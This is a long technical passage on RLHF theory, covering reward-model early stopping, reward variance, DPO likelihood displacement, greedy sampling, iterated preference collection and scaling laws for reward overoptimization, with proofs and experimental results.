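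Stopping reward-model training after about one pass through the data helps limit overfitting. During the first pass, every label is new to the model, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on fresh comparisons. That loss has a finite minimum as long as labellers sometimes disagree. From the second pass on, the model can also lower its training loss by memorizing labels. Repeated responses can cause overfitting even during the first pass, as they did with InstructGPT's shuffled pairs.

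In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison, and if it wins, the MLE gives it an infinitely higher reward than the best response. This is the coverage problem again, but with no limit on the weights to bound the error. For every dataset size above 500 comparisons, they construct a similar problem in which the MLE's loss on fresh comparisons is arbitrarily large with probability at least 9%.

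They also show that if all rewards start equal, each response's reward after one gradient step is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, even if the first response loses to the third, the first scores about 461, the second about −462, and the third 1. The best response still ranks first because one comparison cannot move a reward very far.

In this respect, early stopping acts as a crude form of pessimism. The second and third responses are equally good but end up with very different scores. A response that won 520 of 1,000 comparisons would score 40 and rank above one that won all 20 of its comparisons, which would score 20.

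Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels as well as the model. After each pass, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's current predicted probability. The model learns the reward gap for common pairs before their labels have softened much, while the labels for rare pairs drift to one half before the model has learned anything from them. The method still depends on stopping in time, because the only equilibrium of its equations has every label at one half and every reward gap at zero.

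They tested it in gold-reward experiments on HH-RLHF, using a gold model with 6 billion parameters and learned reward models with 125 million to 3 billion. The loss on unseen comparisons began to rise after one or two passes over the data under ordinary training but kept falling with smoothing. They then trained a small policy against the best checkpoint from each method, chosen by validation loss. The gold reward kept rising with the smoothed reward model but declined within a few thousand steps with the ordinary one, so stopping ordinary reward training early did not prevent overoptimization.

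### The optimal policy in closed form

Written out in full, the optimal policy from which DPO is derived is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, the value of any policy $\pi$ is then

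$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^\star(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only if $\pi = \pi^\star$. A policy's shortfall is therefore exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimum.

The formula does not specify the model's weights. The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, and as Gopalan and colleagues stress, the derivation lets the policy be any distribution. A developer can sample from $\pi^\star$ without computing $Z(x)$, by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$. If the highest reward is 1, most responses score 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, this takes up to about 150 draws for each accepted response.

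Developers instead improve the policy by *policy gradient*, which samples responses and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x, y) - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If the responses that the policy usually gives all have nearly the same reward, the first factor is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times a factor that depends only on the policy.

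### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this observation into a lower bound on training time. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the learned reward over responses sampled from the policy. Let $V_0$ be its average over the training prompts before training starts. For policy gradient with very small steps, the time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least of order

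$$V_0^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the bound ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Razin and colleagues prove it by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small, as is the initial gradient. The gradient therefore cannot grow quickly once training begins, which a small initial gradient alone would not rule out.

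In the other direction, *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning, proves that expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. Its training method therefore favours prompts with high variance.

Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, is a different property. For example, suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, and the policy produces each of the first two almost half the time and the third almost never. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 1 ranks every pair correctly. Another that scores them 0, 1 and 0.5 ranks the last two in the wrong order.

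If each response has its own parameter and there is no KL penalty, training with the second model raises the probability of the middle response from 50% to 90% in about 7 units of time. Training with the first model takes about 660. The first model eventually leads to the better policy, but only after the policy has learned to produce the rare response. Razin and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long, even compared with a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly.

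Their main experiment used a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters and prompts from UltraFeedback, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs and UltraFeedback's responses. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing the ranking. They normalized all scores to a common scale.

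| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

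Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned models and sometimes fell.

After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the one built to be accurate and slow. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so it is unclear from those five which one matters. The compressed reward is cleaner evidence because it differs from the true reward only in how far apart the responses' scores are. An average of variance and accuracy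 predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. In tests of four public reward models with several Pythia and Llama policies, no single reward model produced the largest gain for every policy. Training with the reward model that had the highest variance for all the policies raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gains in true reward.

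In theory, two known methods would remove the slow regions. Natural policy gradient has to invert a matrix with one row and one column for each weight, or about $8 \times 10^{18}$ entries for this Pythia policy. Entropy regularization, which rewards the policy for varied output, often doesn't noticeably help because the number of possible responses is so large.

### Mediocre answers that hold up training

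Learning can also be slow even if the reward variance is high at the start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient for a single prompt and a policy that is linear in fixed features. In the simplest case, the score that determines a response's probability grows at a rate of $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward, so a common response with above-average reward can gain faster than a rarer, better one. Suppose that a bad, a mediocre and an excellent response have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and initial probabilities of 69.9%, 30% and 0.1%. The mediocre response's score at first grows about 120 times as fast as the excellent one's. Once the mediocre response dominates, the variance falls and training can stall for an arbitrarily long time.

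Some errors in the reward therefore help, because a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score removes the obstacle. Shang and colleagues used this analysis to modify ranking accuracy to account for how harmful each error is. The new measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, although the correlation was sometimes weak.

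### When DPO makes preferred answers less likely

DPO needs no policy gradient, but its loss depends only on probability ratios, so training can lower the loss while making both the preferred and the rejected response less likely. If the preferred response falls from 40% to 20% and the rejected one from 40% to 2%, the ratio between them rises from 1 to 10 and the loss falls, while the total probability of all other responses grows from 20% to 78%. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses *likelihood displacement*. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

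Exact optimization of the DPO loss can still put nearly all the probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a policy with a separate parameter for every response, trained on pairs that share no responses and have one label each. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of all the losing responses go to zero and the winning responses keep some probability, however small. The regularization strength $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a policy but does not rule it out.

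Wills and colleagues prove that if the DPO loss is close to its lowest possible value, the policy moves most probability ratios in the direction labellers prefer. As they point out, both responses in a pair may still become less likely, so a low loss does not guarantee better answers.

The loss permits displacement, and training produces it because of the network's geometry. A language model gives each token a vector and scores the token by its inner product with the current hidden state. One DPO step moves the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose that "No" has the vector $(1, 0)$, "Never" has $(1, -0.5)$ and "Yes" has $(-1, 1)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along $(0, 0.5)$, which raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and leaves that of "No" unchanged. The subtraction cancels the component that the two similar tokens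 share, and the remaining direction may favour a token with the opposite meaning.

Razin and colleagues observed this effect in real models. In each run, they trained a model on one prompt with single-token answers and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability. For each model, they averaged this fall over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
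|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah, variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |

In the last row, the fall is the largest but harmless, because the model only changes how it writes the same word.

In a test of safety training, the researchers had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe prompt twice and trained each model to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the pairs were very similar. Because of displacement, training lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The researchers think displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

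### Proposed fixes for displacement

One group of fixes changes the data. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar the two responses' hidden states are, relative to the size of the preferred response's hidden states. This score ranked subsets of UltraFeedback exactly by their degree of displacement, whereas a count of textual edits did not. Training only on the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary text-generation loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Performance deteriorated again when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

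Another fix changes the penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can derive the DPO loss from an objective that applies the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset. Each response contributes $t \log t$ to the penalty, where $t$ is the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, and this term is lowest at $t = 1/e$. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as any response in the data, the optimal policy gives every response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability.

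Pipano and colleagues replace $t \log t$ with $\tfrac12 (\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In the resulting loss, the effective $\beta$ for a response rises as its probability falls. On Reddit summaries with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. The theorem describes one objective that leads to the DPO loss, so it does not prove that DPO training must lose this much probability.

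*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and reduces the displacement with a regularization term that targets those tokens. Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model and train the policy so that its implied reward gaps match the finite gaps given by that model. Their method did about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

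### Does stopping early protect the policy?

Inexact optimization may be a safeguard, since stopping training early gives the policy less time to exploit the reward model's errors. Shang and colleagues prove that if the learned and true rewards differ only on responses that are improbable at the start, training on either one gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. With features of length at most 1 and reward errors of at most 1, their theorem guarantees that the two policies stay within 1% of each other for one unit of time if those responses have a total initial probability below about $9 \times 10^{-7}$. For two units, the limit is $4 \times 10^{-11}$.

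This removes one of the worst cases described in the discussion of coverage, where the exact optimum gave half its probability to a terrible response with a reference probability of $10^{-50}$. A training run that samples a billion responses has about a $10^{-41}$ chance of drawing it. A neural policy could still learn to write such a response if more common responses with similar features also receive rewards that are too high.

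The safeguard slows real improvements as well as errors. In the first coverage example, a response with a reward of 1 starts at a probability of 0.1% and has a probability of 12.9% at the exact optimum. Policy gradient without a KL penalty takes about 670 units of time to reach 12.9%. This delay is useful if the high reward is a mistake, but harmful if the response really is better.

Early stopping also does little about reward model errors on common responses. If the reward model overrates long or flattering answers that the policy already gives often, training raises their probability from the first step. In DPO, displacement can also begin with the first step, so stopping early limits the loss of probability but doesn't prevent it.

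A developer also has to know when to stop training. Held-out comparisons give a usable signal for the reward model. But the learned reward does not show when overoptimization of the policy begins, so the developer needs new judgments of the policy's current responses.

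## Data collected in a single round

The last premise of the standard guarantee fails when a developer collects new judgments of the policy's current responses. Zhu and colleagues can treat the feature differences $z_i$ as constants because all the pairs are fixed before labelling, for example when a developer draws them once from a fixed distribution. In a second round, the responses come from a policy trained on the first round's labels, so the new $z_i$ depend on the errors in those labels.

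This dependence can bias a simple average even if every labeler answers honestly. Suppose a response has a 50% chance of beating a fixed alternative. The developer compares the two once, drops the response if it loses, and compares them once more if it wins. The recorded win rate is 0% with probability 1/2, 50% with probability 1/4, and 100% with probability 1/4. It averages 37.5% instead of 50% because a response that loses the first comparison is never tested again.

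### Martingale bounds

The sum of the residuals in this example still has mean zero. It is −1/2 after an immediate loss, 0 after a win and a loss, and 1 after two wins. Such a running total is a *martingale*, meaning its expected next change is zero given everything so far. The usual example is a gambler's winnings from betting on fair coin tosses. The gambler can base each stake on past results, but no staking rule is profitable on average. In RLHF, choosing the next pair corresponds to setting the stake, and the label corresponds to the coin toss.

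Martingale concentration bounds limit how far such a total is likely to stray from zero, even if the stakes depend on the past. For linear rewards, a standard bound from the theory of linear bandits gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\|\nabla \ell(\theta^\star)\|^2_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1}} \le \frac{1}{4n} \Big[ \sum_j \log\Big(1 + \frac{s_j}{\lambda}\Big) + 2 \log\frac{1}{\delta} \Big].$$

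The sum replaces the effective dimension from the discussion of fixed features. With the same eigenvalues, $1/j^2$, and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the sum is about 308 instead of 157. Letting earlier labels influence the choice of pairs therefore makes this part of the error bound about 1.4 times as large.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses a similar argument for any finite class of $N$ candidate preference functions. For each candidate, the proof divides the likelihood of the labels under the candidate by their likelihood under the true function, then tracks the square root of this ratio. Each new label multiplies the square root by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 and is lower the more the candidate mispredicts the pair. A candidate that is badly wrong on many pairs is therefore very unlikely to fit the labels as well as the true function does. With probability at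 least $1 - \delta$, the squared errors of the MLE's predicted probabilities sum to at most $2\log(N/\delta)$ over the collected pairs. (The printed lemma omits the factor of 2.) For a million candidates, 100,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the root-mean-square error is at most 1.8 percentage points, whatever rule chose the pairs.

These bounds still require each label to have the correct expected value given the earlier data. The true function must belong to the class being fitted, and an annotator's personal taste must not make later residuals predictable from earlier ones. The rule for choosing a pair can use earlier labels but not the pair's own label, so deleting comparisons because an AI judge disagreed with the labeller violates the condition. Like the single-round bound, these bounds cover only errors on the pairs collected.

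### Greedy sampling without added exploration

A policy that always follows the current reward estimate might never try responses that the estimate underrates. Theorists usually prevent this with *optimism*, a bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that the bonus is unnecessary when the objective includes a KL penalty. In each round, the algorithm draws a prompt and samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. It then obtains a label for the pair, refits the MLE to all the data so far, and adopts the exact optimal policy for the new estimate.

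Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, sharpen the result with a short proof for rewards between 0 and 1. The KL-penalized objective is flat near its maximum, so the policy's shortfall in one round is at most $1/\beta$ times a mean squared error of the estimated reward. Because the penalty also limits how far probabilities can move from the reference policy, any two policies the algorithm could use differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$, and data from past policies cover the current one. After $t$ rounds, the squared error is of order $e^{2/\beta}/t$, up to logarithms. Since the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\log T$, the total shortfall, or *regret*, is of order

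$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta} \log T \, \log\frac{N T}{\delta}.$$

Without a KL penalty, regret typically grows as $\sqrt{T}$. The 2025 bound also contained the *eluder dimension*, which measures how long new data can remain unpredictable from earlier data and can be large for rich function classes. Wang and colleagues replace the eluder dimension with $\log T$.

The exponential factor is a serious limitation. Wang and colleagues give explicit constants for a learner that observes noisy rewards directly. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, their bound on the squared error falls below 1, the largest possible error, after about 28,000 rounds when $\beta = 1$ and the horizon is $10^5$ rounds. When $\beta = 0.1$ and the horizon is $10^{13}$ rounds, reaching that point takes about 4 trillion rounds. Optimistic algorithms have better guarantees when the penalty is weak. In a simulation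 with three prompts and three responses, greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the optimistic algorithm overtook it as the penalty weakened.

The result also depends on measuring success by the KL-penalized objective. If the reference probability of an excellent response is $10^{-12}$ and $\beta = 0.1$, even the optimal policy gives it a probability of at most about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, so never trying it barely lowers the algorithm's score on this objective. A developer who wants to discover such responses needs a different method. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls the usual practice of relying on the policy's own randomness sample-inefficient.

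Greedy sampling doesn't require data to be collected in a single round, and it replaces the coverage assumption with the factor $e^{2/\beta}$, but the other assumptions remain. The true reward must belong to a class chosen in advance, and the learner must find the exact MLE and sample from the exact optimal policy. Prompts must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Given the pair of responses, each label must be independent of the past and follow Bradley–Terry. A second version of the theorem allows general preferences, but the true preference function must then belong to the chosen class.

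Other results change some of these conditions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the realizability assumption and obtains a regret bound that depends explicitly on how wrong the function class is. Its theorem applies to optimistic algorithms, so it does not extend the greedy result. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves that greedy sampling works for another family of preferences if the link function is logistic and the second response comes from a policy with good coverage. Its bound grows as $d^4 (\log T)^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. For 4,096 features, $d^4$ is about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$.

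### Rounds of collection in practice

Developers collect comparisons in batches instead of refitting the reward model after each label. In the usual loop, each new batch compares responses from the latest policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Anthropic's 2022 assistant with the first use of this approach. Anthropic's reward model was unreliable among high-scoring responses, which the company attributed to a lack of data there. Each round of policy training restarted from the supervised model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) also lists Llama 2 and Gemini among the pipelines that retrain the reward model on the current policy's responses. The training data for Nemotron 3.5 also included newly collected preferences.

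When comparisons are collected in batches, each batch of pairs is fixed after the earlier rounds end and before its own labels arrive, so a developer can apply the single-round theorem to the latest batch alone. The resulting error bound doesn't use the labels from earlier rounds. With four rounds of 25,000 comparisons, the bound from the last round is about twice as large as the bound from a single round of 100,000. A martingale bound lets the developer use the labels from all four rounds.

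Besides the responses, production teams also update evaluation prompts and safety policies between rounds, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If a new safety policy changes which answer labellers should prefer, the old labels describe a different reward, and neither kind of bound justifies pooling them with the new ones.

### Preference data from other models

Public preference datasets such as MultiPref contain responses that the developer's policy did not generate. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes how, for Llama 3, earlier versions of the model generated candidate responses for ranking. Such data may come from several rounds of another developer's training, and they are also off-policy.

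Reusing responses has little effect on the noise calculation. If all the responses existed before labelling began, the $z_i$ are still constants, even if the models that wrote them were trained on other labels. A problem arises only if the dataset's publisher selected pairs based on their labels.

Coverage suffers more. The greedy-sampling paper also treats a fixed dataset, and there the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

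$$\max_{x,\,y,\,y'} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}{\mu_1(y \mid x)\, \mu_2(y' \mid x)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the distributions of the first and second responses in the data. Suppose that the other models are ten times less likely than the reference policy to write each of two responses. The coefficient is then at least 100, because the two ratios multiply. Earlier generations of the same model probably write more similar answers than unrelated models do, which would keep the coefficient lower.

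### Four rounds with a known reward

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated data collection in a gold-reward experiment, in which a reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the preference labels. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected preferences for 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, trained a new reward model, and optimized the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). They varied three design choices and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

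| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The newest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Which reward the policy maximizes | The newest model, the mean or minimum over all models so far, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller models; with the larger ones, the mean and minimum came close to pooling the data |
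| Where the policy starts | The supervised model, the last policy, or a mixture of old and new weights | The supervised model was the most robust |

In the first round, the gold score fell sharply below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive for all three ways of combining data when the policy started from the supervised model. One of the three used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so fresh responses helped even without a larger training set.

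The advantage of pooling could come from collecting data over several rounds or from having more labels. The fourth pooled reward model had four times as much data as the first, and Wolf and colleagues connect its success to earlier evidence that more data reduce overoptimization. They report no run with 4,000 comparisons collected in one round, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

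Gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. The average learned and gold scores moved closer together, but their distributions still diverged at high KL. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. With the smaller reward model, their average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Mixing old and new weights improved the average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

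Further rounds of data collection and retraining are not generally guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues relate the process to *performative prediction*, the study of models that change their own future data. A reward model is stable if retraining it on responses from the policy optimized against it returns the same model. A theorem guarantees convergence if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the response distribution changes only slightly when the reward does. Policy optimization can violate the last condition. At $\beta = 0.0001$, changing the reward gap between two responses by 0.001 would change their odds under the optimal policy by a factor of about 22,000.

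### Errors that later rounds repair or repeat

Repeated rounds of data collection correct overrated responses most easily, because the policy produces them often and labellers see them. In the four-response example from the discussion of coverage, the failed estimate predicts that $a_1$ beats $a_3$ 81% of the time. If the next round compares them 100 times, $a_1$ will lose about 71 times.

Underrating a response is harder to correct because the new policy may rarely produce it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, an underrated response's probability can fall to 1/22,000 of what it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy gave the response 1% of the time, the new policy may give it once in 2 million draws. Greedy sampling keeps such responses in the data by drawing the second response in each comparison from the reference policy. The usual loop draws both from the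 current policy, so only the older comparisons contain the underrated response, which is another reason to pool them with the new ones.

When the reward class is too small, the best fit depends on which pairs are common, so retraining a reward model on the current policy's responses can make it worse elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure *alignment collapse*: the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the policy's responses reinforces those errors. In their simulation, a policy chose points in a 10-dimensional space and a small neural network learned the true utility from scores. The policy first approached the best point and then drifted away. Collapse was particularly likely when the network could not represent the true utility.

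A small reward model does not make collapse inevitable, since Wolf and colleagues observed improvement with reward models that were also far smaller than the gold model. They had their best results when they kept all the data and restarted the policy. In the simulation, the reward model trained on only the latest 50 samples, with five new ones per iteration, and the policy was never reset.

Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimization*, which lowers the score of responses whose reward the next update is likely to reduce. They compared it with ordinary iterated training on Llama-3.2-1B, using another language model as the judge. One version consulted the simulated labeller while selecting responses and won 63% of decided comparisons. Another, which a developer could use without those extra labels, estimated the correction from two successive reward models and won 55%. These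 tests compared final policies, so they do not show whether ordinary training made the language model worse from one round to the next.

When people disagree, a new round of comparisons can change which response the fitted reward favours. In the colour example, the reward favours red only while green is common among the compared responses. A policy trained on that reward rarely says green, so a reward fitted only to the next round's comparisons can favour blue, the majority's choice. But if preferences form a cycle, a strongly optimized policy may keep switching responses from round to round.

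More rounds do not remove errors that all labellers share. In the earlier example, a bias raised a response's win rate from 50% to 53%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a fixed reference policy, this bias raises the response's odds to about 3.3 times their original value, however many rounds are run. Gauthier and colleagues note that some iterative methods instead apply the KL penalty relative to the previous round's policy. The increase then compounds each round, so after four rounds the odds are about 120 times their original value, even though the labellers' bias has not changed.

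## Predictions that held up and predictions that did not

None of the seven premises holds exactly in ordinary language-model training. Researchers have tested several of the theory's predictions, mostly in gold-reward experiments, and a few still fit the results closely.

### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

A policy that is $K$ nats from the reference policy can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in average true reward, where $\sigma$ measures how much the true reward varies among the reference policy's responses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove this with the entropy inequality, which holds for any function $f$ of the response:

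$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

(The inequality follows from the fact that the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{f}$ cannot be negative.) Let $\mu$ be the average true reward under the reference policy, and set $f = t(r^\star - \mu)$ for some $t > 0$. If the true reward is Gaussian under the reference policy, the last term equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

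$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^\star] - \mu \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For best-of-8,192 sampling, $K$ is at most $\log 8{,}192 - 8{,}191/8{,}192$, or about 8.0 nats, so the gain cannot exceed about 4.0 standard deviations. Selecting by the true reward would gain about 3.8 standard deviations, so the bound is nearly tight.

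The proof depends on the upper tail of the true reward, but not on any property of the reward model, the labels or the training algorithm. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the bound holds whenever the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that somewhat heavier tails add a term $cK$. For example, if the reward had an exponential upper tail, best-of-8,192 would gain 8.6 standard deviations, far above the Gaussian-tail bound of 4.0 but within Mroueh's heavier-tail bound of 12.0.

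Rare excellent answers cause the same difficulty. In the first coverage example, one response in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, so the standard deviation is 0.032. A policy that always gives the good response is 6.9 nats from the reference policy, and its mean reward is 32 standard deviations higher. The theorem still holds, but only with a $\sigma$ much larger than the standard deviation.

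The formula for $K$ can greatly overstate the true divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. When $K$ is overstated, the bound on the gain still holds but is looser.

### The curve and its later fall

The square-root pattern was an observation before it was a theorem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons exactly, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a policy with 1.2 billion. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, two formulas described the gold reward:

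$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, and then confirmed it at $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

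The best-of-n formula starts as a straight line in $\sqrt{K}$, as the bound allows, and then bends down. The gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, or at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times for the reinforcement learning formula. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small $\sqrt{K}$, because its slope grows without limit as $\sqrt{K}$ approaches zero and would exceed the bound's slope of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Gao and colleagues also doubted that it holds near the origin.

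Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same improvement. This is consistent with an upper bound on the improvement possible at a given KL divergence, because a policy can also change in ways that don't affect reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of a gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in $K$.

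The bound does not predict the fall in true reward, and ordinary noise does not explain it. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, then on average half of any gain in learned reward is real. Best-of-8,192 sampling would gain about 2.7 standard deviations of true reward, compared with 3.8 without noise, and true reward would never start to fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to errors on responses unlike the training data.

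Mroueh derives an upper bound that can fall, because it subtracts from $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ a term proportional to the KL divergence of the policy that is optimal for the true reward. If that divergence also equalled $K$, the bound would have the same form as the best-of-n curve. But the derivation assumes that the learned reward overestimates the true one by an amount that grows with distance from the reference policy. It shows how overestimation lowers the bound, but not how much overestimation a given dataset will produce.

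Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of repeated data collection. Splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds should add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward, so the second round adds more than twice as much as the fourth. This roughly matches the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which gains flattened after three rounds. But the formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, and the most robust design in that experiment restarted the policy each round.

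### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues made a prediction that earlier experiments had not already suggested. They imagine a large universe of responses with independent Gaussian rewards, in which a share $p$ of the responses are suitable answers to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons, every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^\star] - \mu \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

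The second limit comes from the number of responses compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about responses that were not compared, so a policy can at best pick the best one that was. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses achieves a gain of the same order, even with noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

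With $p = 1$, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by just over a third.

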